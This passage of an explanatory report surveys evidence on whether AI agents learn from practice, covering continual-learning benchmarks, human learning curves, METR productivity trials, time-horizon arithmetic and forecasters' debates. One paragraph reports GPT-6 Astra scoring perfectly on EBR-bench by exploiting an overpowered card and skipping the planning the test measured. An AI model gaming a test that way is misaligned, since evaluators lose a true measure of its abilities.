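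| 5. Update without confusing old and new | Mostly unmet | Further training can damage or mix up earlier knowledge, and replacing outdated facts remains largely untested |
| 6. Improve through practice with feedback | Partly met | SEAL learned to write better training material, using questions with known answers |

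## Tests of whether agents improve with practice

An exam can show whether an agent has stored a fact or can find it. Improvement is harder to test because it requires comparing two performances, and something other than practice may have caused the difference.

Suppose one agent fixes 80 per cent of the faults in the billing program and another fixes 55 per cent. The first is more useful, but its score doesn't prove that it learned, because it might have fixed 80 per cent in its first week too. A score that rises over the year doesn't prove learning either, since the later faults may have been easier.

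*Continual Learning Bench* deals with both problems by running each agent twice on the same series of tasks. In one run the agent keeps what it has learned, and in the other the software resets it before every task. The *gain* is

gain = (K − R) / (M − R)

Here K is the agent's average score when it keeps its memory, R is its average score with resets, and M is the highest possible score. If the second agent fixes only 40 per cent of the faults with resets, its gain is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 25 per cent, which means that experience has closed a quarter of the gap between its score with resets and a perfect score. If the first agent fixes 80 per cent with or without resets, its gain is zero.

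An agent can show a high gain because it does badly without its memory, so the score itself still matters. *PAST-Bench* (2026) points out that many tests leave the text of earlier tasks in the context window, so an agent may do better only because it can reread that text. PAST-Bench clears the context between sessions, so any improvement has to come from stored notes, skills or rules.

### The human learning curve

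People who repeat a task improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that the same law describes this in tasks as different as making cigars and reading inverted text:

T(N) = T(1) × N⁻ᵇ

T(N) is the time a person takes on attempt N, and b measures how fast they learn. If b is 0.32, every doubling of practice cuts the time by a fifth.

Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort disputed this *power law of practice* in 2000. They argued that the curve comes from averaging many people's results. Fast learners produce the steep drop at the start of the average and slow learners produce its long tail, even if no individual follows a power law. The individual records they examined fitted an exponential curve better, meaning that a person closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap to their best performance with each attempt.

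The table compares the power and exponential curves for a repair that takes ten minutes the first time. The power curve has b = 0.32. On the exponential curve, the fastest possible time is four minutes, and each attempt closes a third of the remaining gap to that time.

| Attempt | Power law, minutes | Exponential, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
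| 16 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

With noisy data, the two would be hard to tell apart over the first 16 attempts. After that, only one person keeps improving. A job also involves many tasks, with new ones added over time, so a worker could keep improving for years even if they master each task quickly.

Agents have a learning curve too, at least within a single long session. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research team at ByteDance, gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Average performance after t hours closely followed

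S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ / t)ᵝ)

where Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢ is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. For GPT-5.5 the ceiling was 60 per cent, the halfway time 0.9 hours and β 0.53, which gives about 31 per cent after one hour and 48 per cent after twelve. Late in a session, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as a power of time, as in Newell and Rosenbloom's law. But this is an average over many tasks, so Heathcote's objection applies here as well: an agent that improves in sudden jumps on each task could still produce a smooth curve overall.

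ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* announcement reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete levels of unfamiliar games. Both results concern learning within one task or game, whereas the maintainer of the billing program also gets better from one fault to the next.

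### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

In July 2026, agents showed almost no sign of learning from repeated attempts at a hard task. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The tested portion takes an experienced player two to four hours and has 21 objectives, of which an expert reached 20. Models had the rulebook and could take notes, but their scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started at a higher level.

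Part of the problem was tactical. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and practice didn't reduce this.

The models also explored too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the best may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. The models' poor notes could not have been the only obstacle, because even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

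People and agents differed in a similar way in simpler games. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment in which Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 games of three kinds. Most students shifted from moves with the largest immediate reward to moves whose rewards came later. On the measure chosen for each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved. Four kinds of agent designed to improve themselves did so only briefly and inconsistently. They reflected on their games but rarely made lasting changes to how they played as a result.

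GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then got perfect scores on more than half of its attempts at EBR-bench, Epoch AI reported on 7 October. It had found a way to exploit one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so the strategy was legitimate, but it let Astra skip much of the planning the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a separate measure of learning: a model's better score from the last two games of a ten-game run, minus its better score from a two-game run in which it is told that both games count. In July this difference was zero or negative for every model. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three.

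In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch AI published this analysis after Google released Neon on 18 November 2026, less than five months after the launch article reported no improvement.

The human figures come from 13 people who played under similar conditions for up to 60 hours. A person's memory can't be reset, so Epoch AI subtracted each player's best score in their first two games from their best in the last two. The players knew that the early games wouldn't count and may have experimented more in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. But some of them already knew the game and had less to learn. The comparison "almost as much as humans" is therefore approximate, but the change in the models since July is much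 too large for the method to explain.

The models also improved with little help. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

### Puzzles that come back

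EBR-bench repeats the same part of the same game. At work, however, a problem may return weeks later in a different form, after the agent has dealt with many others. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) reproduces this situation with puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another.

The stream has 25 puzzles, each of which appears eight times with a new grid. A puzzle typically appears about three times in a burst, then doesn't return for about thirty turns. Each appearance starts a new conversation, so the agent can rely only on what it saved. Because the grid is new each time, an old answer is useless, but an agent that saved the puzzle's rule can solve it immediately.

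Feedback costs money, in effect. The agent has a budget of 16 points per appearance. A demonstration of the rule costs one point and so does a wrong answer, with a limit of eight each. If the agent fails, it loses all 16 points. The share of the possible learning that it achieves is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

U is the average percentage of its budget that the agent uses. U₀ is the percentage the same agent uses when its memory is wiped before each appearance of a puzzle, and U* is the percentage an agent with perfect memory would use, since it would draw on the budget only the first time it saw each puzzle. Suppose the wiped agent uses 40 per cent. With perfect memory, it would draw on the budget in only one appearance in eight, so it would use about 5 per cent. An agent that uses 26 per cent has learned (40 − 26) / (40 − 5), or 0.4, of what it could.

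After the stream, the researchers stopped all learning and tested each agent on new grids for the familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never seen. The table shows how much less each agent spent than the wiped agent. "None" means the researchers could not distinguish any saving from chance.

| Agent | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default memory | None | None |
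| GLM-5.3 Flash, default memory | 0.25 | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, default memory, three scaffolds | None | None |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored demonstrations replayed automatically | 0.44 | None |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to keep one tested program per puzzle | 0.74 | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, told the same, three scaffolds | 0.62 to 0.72 | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 0.57 | 0.29 |

By default, a simple cache of old demonstrations beat the agents' own notes, even though the instructions told the agents that puzzles would return and that they would lose a point for every demonstration. One scaffold kept an entry for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. Another loaded its saved skills every time a puzzle came back, but those skills held only general advice. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its scaffold usually failed to load the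 right one.

Asking the agents to save anything that might help made little difference to most of them. GPT-6 Luna showed a clear saving of 0.42 in one scaffold and no measurable saving in the other two. Telling the agents exactly what to save worked much better. They were told to write a program that solved the puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, and run it when the puzzle came back. GLM and GPT-6 Luna had clearly been able to do this all along. The much smaller Qwen model couldn't use the advice until GLM also wrote Qwen's notes, and even then Qwen's saving was only 0.34.

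The result is striking, but the advice contains much of the solution. The researchers knew that each puzzle would return with the same rule and that a short program could express it. Nobody could have told the maintainer of the billing program in advance to store "one program per fault", because fixing the next fault may require two old facts that she learned years apart.

The results on new puzzles show whether an agent became a better solver or only stored solutions. All the puzzles have rules built from the same 160 basic functions, so an agent could have noticed recurring parts and reused them. None of the agents that relied on notes did so to any measurable extent. Training the weights did help. Qwen attempted each puzzle, GLM provided the reply it would have given at the same point, and training moved Qwen towards those replies. Afterwards Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles,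 compared with 13 to 26 before training.

Some of that improvement came from learning to operate the scaffold, which had made the untrained Qwen worse at the puzzles. Qwen also had a stronger model to copy, as an apprentice does, and Lenton and colleagues failed when they tried to train it without a teacher. When they trained one copy of Qwen on two users' separate puzzles, its saving on new puzzles rose to 0.40. With four users it was 0.39, so the extra variety brought no further gain.

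### Tasks closer to office work

Continual Learning Bench covers six fields, including software, disease outbreaks and sales forecasts. In its database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with odd conventions, such as listing electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

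When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 per cent. It used the simplest method, keeping the whole history in its context window. With a notepad, the same model gained 18.2 per cent and its overall score was far lower. ACE, a system that updates a "playbook" of lessons after every task, gained 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. Agents often formed a mistaken belief early and kept it after feedback showed it was wrong.

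These results are already old. Anthropic's newer models gained much more from their notes on the database task, and the top three entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark are models from early 2026. The advantage of keeping everything in context would disappear once the history became too long to fit, as it would in most jobs.

Two other benchmarks, AgentCL and PATH-Bench (both 2026), test memory by repeating tasks. According to Lenton and colleagues, they either rerun a series of tasks or repeat an earlier task later in the series. The repeated tasks don't change, so an agent could succeed by remembering its answer.

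Experience often saves agents time on open-ended research tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents with and without resets. Agents that kept their memory generally found useful solutions sooner, but the lead varied in length, and the effect on the final result differed widely between agents and kinds of task. Sonnet 4.6 benefited most clearly and almost caught up with the stronger Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, the main effect of unfamiliarity on METR's outside contractors was to slow them down on small jobs.

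### When experience gets in the way

Keeping material from earlier work can also make an agent perform worse. In a session that never resets, old text, half-finished files and earlier mistakes build up along with anything useful.

*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes how Romain Froger and colleagues tested whether agents improve with practice. They turned two standard tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, the files and the results of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences.

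Agents have similar trouble when they take over another agent's unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested five leading agents on programming tasks that other agents had started. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, completed 71.4 per cent of one set of tasks when it started fresh but only 36.5 per cent when it continued another agent's work. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2 to 20.0 per cent on another set. People who inherit code complain of the same problem, and almost all the code in a ten-year-old billing program was written by someone else.

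In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data analyses, resetting the working environment partway through helped on tasks where agents did badly without a reset and hurt on tasks where they did well. Some of this may be chance, because a second attempt tends to look better after an unlucky run and worse after a lucky one. Agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, which suggests that they were checking less and relying more on their earlier work.

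An agent can get worse at old tasks even when neither its weights nor its memory has changed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, stored skills or specialist helpers in stages, across 802 tasks in 17 series. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7 per cent because the agent had more helpers to choose from. Letting agents learn as they worked produced uneven results, and the methods that best protected old abilities often made agents slower to use new ones. The benchmark never takes anything away, so it doesn't test whether agents stop relying on tools that have been retired, as happens in real workplaces.

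Training can reduce these problems. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries tasks and training makes its more successful actions more likely. Developers usually start each practice task from a clean state, so the model never has to deal with problems it caused in earlier tasks. Froger and colleagues instead trained agents on whole sequences of tasks. The agents became more reliable, and according to Voss, the benefit carried over to kinds of task they hadn't practised.

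Training without resets between tasks also works for robots. *CRONOS* (2026) compared robot-control models trained with and without these resets. Performance was about equal on the first task of a sequence. On the second, a model called OpenVLA succeeded 40 per cent of the time after training without resets and 26 per cent after ordinary training, and the gap was wider by the fourth task. Models trained without resets acquire a general ability to keep working in surroundings they have already altered, but they still have to learn the particular workplace after training ends.

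### Hours of play and years of work

Ten games of Earthborne Rangers would take a person 20 to 40 hours. *MetaClaw* (2026), one of the longer simulations of office work, covers 44 workdays with 934 questions. By comparison, outside hires and Microsoft's new developers kept improving for years. The tests therefore cover the steep first part of the learning curve, where the power law and the exponential look similar.

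These tests also make practice unusually effective. A puzzle has one rule, and the agent finds out immediately whether its answer is correct. In the 30-day part of MetaClaw's test, each question comes with the result of the previous one. These conditions are close to those that Kahneman and Klein set for trustworthy intuition. A rulebook also puts nearly all the rules in writing. An agent finds out at once if it breaks a rule of the game, but if it edits the invoicing code in the last week of a quarter, it might not hear about a problem until an accountant complains a month later.

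A better test would put two copies of an agent to work on the same real program for a year. Both could search the company's files, but only one would keep its notes and any training from its work there. If the gap in performance were larger in the fiftieth week than in the fifth, the copy that kept its notes and training would still be learning. Adding a third copy with notes from a different company would show how much of the advantage came from knowing this program rather than from learning how to work in general.

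On present evidence, agents partly meet the sixth requirement, and they meet more of it than they did in mid-2026. The best models now improve at a difficult game over tens of hours using only their own notes and summaries. Agents can also reuse solutions to recurring problems if they are told, or work out, what to keep. Improving on new problems is much harder with notes, and in Continual-ARC it required training the weights with a stronger model as the teacher. The original prediction was that an agent would do about as well in its fiftieth week on the billing program as in its first. EBR-bench suggests this was too pessimistic about the first week or so, but none of these tests lasts long enough to check the later weeks.

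## What forecasters infer, and what familiarity is worth in real work

Forecasters were using research on chess masters and fire officers before language models could do much useful work. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala used it to ask how far AI might surpass people, and how soon. Forecasters now also argue about the narrower question of whether AI agents can learn a job by doing it.

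### From human experts to superhuman ones

Sotala starts from a claim he finds in Ericsson and Klein: expertise consists mainly of *mental representations*, which tell an expert what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. People build them through practice with feedback. His argument about AI then goes as follows:

1. An expert's representations pick out the smallest set of cues needed to act well, so they are close to the best solution. Machine learning also looks for the most useful cues, so AI systems should develop roughly human-like representations.
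2. Experts use their representations to recognise patterns and to simulate what would happen if they acted.
3. Human simulations are small. Klein puts the usual limit at about three causes and six steps, and suspects that working memory is responsible. AI systems could run far larger ones.
4. Slightly better simulation may bring large gains. The best participants in a forecasting tournament predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, although they probably didn't consider vastly more factors.
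5. AI systems could learn much of what they need from records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. An AI system could study many games at once, and could test its predictions about people against recorded conversations.

Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully constrain AI in practice, and he cannot identify a minimum time for reaching superhuman ability. It therefore remains plausible that an AI system could become dominant within days or weeks. But not knowing a minimum time is no evidence that the time will be short.

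The first step is the least secure. Sotala adopts it partly because he knew of no serious alternative account of expertise, but Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion largely through search. The best representation also depends on how much time and memory are available for thinking. A fire officer needs to work from few cues because he has seconds to act and a small working memory. A system that can read a thousand pages before answering isn't under the same pressure. The experiments on tracking objects in boxes suggest that language models sometimes work differently, since a model could answer questions about one box without keeping a record of all the boxes.

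Sotala's conclusion can hold even if AI systems lack human-like representations, because they only have to predict well. But human expertise would then be a weaker guide to how an agent will learn a workplace, or how long that will take. Sotala warns that adding computer memory is not the same as enlarging working memory, which may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant. The models that confused old values with new ones, despite having plenty of room, support that warning.

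His point about records applies to the billing program. Its change history is a little like a collection of published games, because an agent could read a fault report from 2021, guess the cause, and then look up the repair to check its guess. But the history often doesn't show why people made a change or which explanations they ruled out first. An agent could become a superb programmer by studying records and still lack some of what the maintainer knows.

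### What agents add when people know the code

In early 2025, METR tested AI tools on people in the maintainer's position. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers had expected to save time.

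One likely reason is that developers who already know where a change belongs gain little from a tool that has to find out, and they then spend time checking its work. In the trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they were more familiar with. But the trial included no newcomers, so it didn't measure how much AI would have helped someone who didn't know the projects.

The result is a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026) reports a second experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

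| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Others ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall but 12 per cent on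 tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit.

The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. They seem to have gained less from AI than the returning group, though the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. If familiarity with a large, old program were the main obstacle to gaining from AI, the new developers should have gained more.

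By mid-2026, one engineer with agents could do far more than these percentages suggest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Translating a program is unusual because nearly all the knowledge it requires is in the files. The old code specifies what the new code should do, and anyone can run both versions and compare them. The project also had Sumner, who started Bun, and he or another experienced engineer could judge which differences mattered. So the result doesn't show that agents can do without years of familiarity with a program.

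If agents translated the billing program in the same way, they would copy the resend job and its ten-minute wait without needing to know about the old mail server. The new program would send duplicate invoices, just as the old one does. Somebody would have to know why the job exists to notice that it no longer makes sense.

In both the trial and the translation, a person supplied at least some of the local knowledge and the agent supplied speed. We can't infer from either how an agent would do in a workplace where nobody could answer its questions. A fairer test would repeat a large translation with two supervisors of equal general skill, one who knew the program and one who had never seen it.

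### Newcomers as the yardstick

Many forecasts of AI capability rely on *time horizons*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. A simple version is

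p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks.

The value of t depends on whose work is timed. METR mostly hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work quickly. They know their field but not the project. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

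That is a fair comparison between agents and newcomers, but an employer may be comparing an agent with the maintainer. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers on a few small jobs. If the maintainer of the billing program has the same advantage, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take her

8 / 5 = 1.6 hours, or 8 / 18 ≈ 0.44 hours, which is about 27 minutes.

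An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then have an even chance on jobs that take her between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours. To have the same chance on eight hours of *her* work, its horizon would have to grow 5 to 18 times. Each doubling multiplies it by two, so it needs

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 to log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 doublings.

The number of months this represents depends on how fast horizons are growing. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The other rows use figures that METR (2026) published in January.

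| Doubling time | If the maintainer is 5 times as fast | If she is 18 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 8 months | 15 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 7 months | 12 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 10 months | 18 months |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 15 months | 27 months |

On the latest trend, the maintainer's familiarity is equivalent to 8 to 15 months of general AI progress. That is a substantial delay for someone who expects agents to transform software work in 2027, but it hardly matters to someone who expects this in the 2040s.

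### Why the sum breaks down

The calculation scales task time by a constant factor to account for familiarity, but the contractors' extra time looked more like a fixed hour to hour and a half per job. If that held for longer work, a maintainer would need about six and a half hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight. The gap would be log₂ (8 / 6.5), or 0.3 doublings, which is about one month. Researchers would have to time maintainers and newcomers on the same long tasks to choose between one month and fifteen.

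A bigger problem is that the agent stays a newcomer throughout the calculation. METR runs each agent six times on each task, and every run starts fresh. In a workplace, the agent could keep notes. Suppose that k is the maintainer's advantage over a newcomer, and that familiarity lets an agent handle tasks g times as long as it otherwise could. With a doubling time of D, the remaining delay is

D × log₂ (k / g)

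If k is 5 and g is 2.5, one doubling is left, which takes 3.6 months. If g reaches 5, the delay disappears even if the underlying model doesn't improve. Familiarity could therefore close the gap in a few weeks of work at one company, while the general trend would take most of a year. Tests that start every run from scratch can't measure g.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because task length is a poor measure of difficulty for work that depends on local knowledge. An agent might succeed on week-long programming tasks and still fail a ten-minute one because it doesn't know about the quarter-end rule. More doublings won't help if the rule isn't in any file and nobody mentions it.

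Data from inside AI companies suggest that something makes real work harder than METR's tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Dividing 40 hours by 5 and by 18 gives a range of 2.2 to 8 hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents therefore succeed just under half the time on tasks near the lower end of the range, as one would expect if OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well.

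The match could easily be a coincidence. Research tasks are also less tidy than METR's, and OpenAI may have estimated their length differently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of measurement more systematically, at an 80 per cent success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and argues that the gap is growing.

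Familiarity could account for a good part of this. If insiders are 18 times as fast as newcomers, a 33-fold gap shrinks to less than 2-fold. If they are only 5 times as fast, it is still about 7-fold. But Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from a general index of AI capability. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success is only about 12 minutes. The agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks but fail a fifth of those lasting a few minutes, so something besides length is evidently causing failures. Missing local knowledge would produce this pattern, because a short task can depend on one unrecorded fact as easily as a long one. Vague instructions would also produce it, as would a few kinds of work that agents do badly at any length.

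Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the agent has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results show that general skill isn't yet enough, but not whether the agents fell short because they lacked local knowledge or because they had poor judgement. Epoch AI could test this by giving the same tasks to capable people in their first week.

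### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

The best-known argument that agents need this ability comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to edit transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. A new human editor might have done no better at first. But his editors had improved by noticing what he and the audience liked, while the models started from the same point every time.

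Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next student written notes on the first student's mistakes. No set of notes would be good enough. Models picked up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. A coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

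He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because AI systems could do many tasks but couldn't build up context as employees do. He also saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel as well as a human editor would.

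The saxophone comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words, and less well for most of what the maintainer knows. An agent's "student" is its next session, which has the same abilities and can read a long file in seconds, so a note about slow receipts loses little in the handover. Klein's research with nurses also shows that patiently questioning experts can turn some of their unspoken knowledge into written rules.

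In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) put more weight on knowledge of particular workplaces. A biologist had told him that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training process for each task, he argued, would cost more than it saved.

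Patel also saw evidence in AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this training would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn on the job soon. But an AI company might reasonably train a model once so that every copy can use a spreadsheet, even if each copy could learn it alone. Patel accepts this for common tools but says such training can't cover skills that only one company needs.

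Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the June essay but disputed that training is unlike human learning. He guessed that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning could do the same, using comments from colleagues or the model's own judgement of its work. Models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree. He also thought that agents in 2025 usually failed at programming because they were confused or managed long tasks badly, and that learning wasn't yet the main obstacle.

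That last point supports Patel more now than it did at the time. Models have become much better at long tasks, so missing local knowledge should now account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Could AI research remove the bottleneck?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of Patel's description but disagreed about the date. He gave a 50% chance that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI would first become better than people at programming, which would speed up AI research and so solve the remaining problems sooner than today's pace suggests. On this view, agents can reach that point by being good at just one kind of work in a few companies, without deep knowledge of every workplace.

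*AI 2027* describes the transition as gradual. Developers fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on new data that includes records of its own work. The early 2027 version of this process is clumsy, and a more efficient one replaces it later that year.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn like a person when it lacks a child's basic ability to learn. This objection isn't decisive, because researchers have designed planes without being able to fly, and models have already helped to solve problems that people couldn't. The objection is stronger if AI research depends on local knowledge, such as which experiments a team has already tried and why the code has an odd setting.

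More recent evidence supports part of each view. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

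A doubling would move the early end of Patel's range to the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's date. In December 2025, Patel thought that human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. A year has passed, which leaves 4 to 9 years of work by his estimate, and at twice the speed that would take 2 to 4.5 years. This assumes that the speed-up applies to the problem of learning, and that Patel hadn't already allowed for one.

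It may not apply, because some research is harder to speed up. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Poor judgement probably explains part of this, but a useful design also depends on knowing what METR has already tried and what it still needs, which a new employee wouldn't know either.

### Are notes and context enough?

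Others think agents can learn a job without any breakthrough. In February 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted that skills and context would solve the problem well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. He sees a practical drawback in putting local knowledge into a model's weights, because companies release better models every few months and an employer would have to repeat the training each time or stay one model behind. Notes work with the next model immediately.

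Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, changed his mind that month after using new programming agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones. He describes cases where the agent found that an unrelated project from two months before had problems with a dataset, and allowed for them in the new plan. Ball argues that an engineer learns this kind of thing over weeks on a job.

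This is a good example because nobody told the agent that the old project was relevant. It is the closest parallel in this debate to the maintainer thinking of the mail server. But the connection was easy to find, since both projects used the same dataset and the files were on the same machine.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise expects that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. The computer scientist Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more doubtful, pointing out that people still choose and prepare the data a model learns from. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add the new knowledge without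 overwriting the old.

With the year nearly over, Mowshowitz and Douglas look partly right. Agents keep much better notes than they did in February, and the best now improve over repeated plays of EBR-bench. This may not be good enough for a job, and Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest that it isn't yet.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect such mixed results. He says people use "continual learning" for two different things. One is a very long context that loses little quality, which he thought likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The other is solving the "first day on the job" problem, so that an agent becomes as good as a person at the odd, specialised things one job requires. He thinks this would need reinforcement learning aimed at whatever that agent deals with.

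Nesov's distinction fits the experiments on practice better than the other positions do. In Continual-ARC, notes helped agents with puzzles they had already seen, but only training the weights helped with new ones. If workplaces are similar, an agent with excellent notes would know that the resend job exists but could still be slow to recognise a new fault of the same kind.

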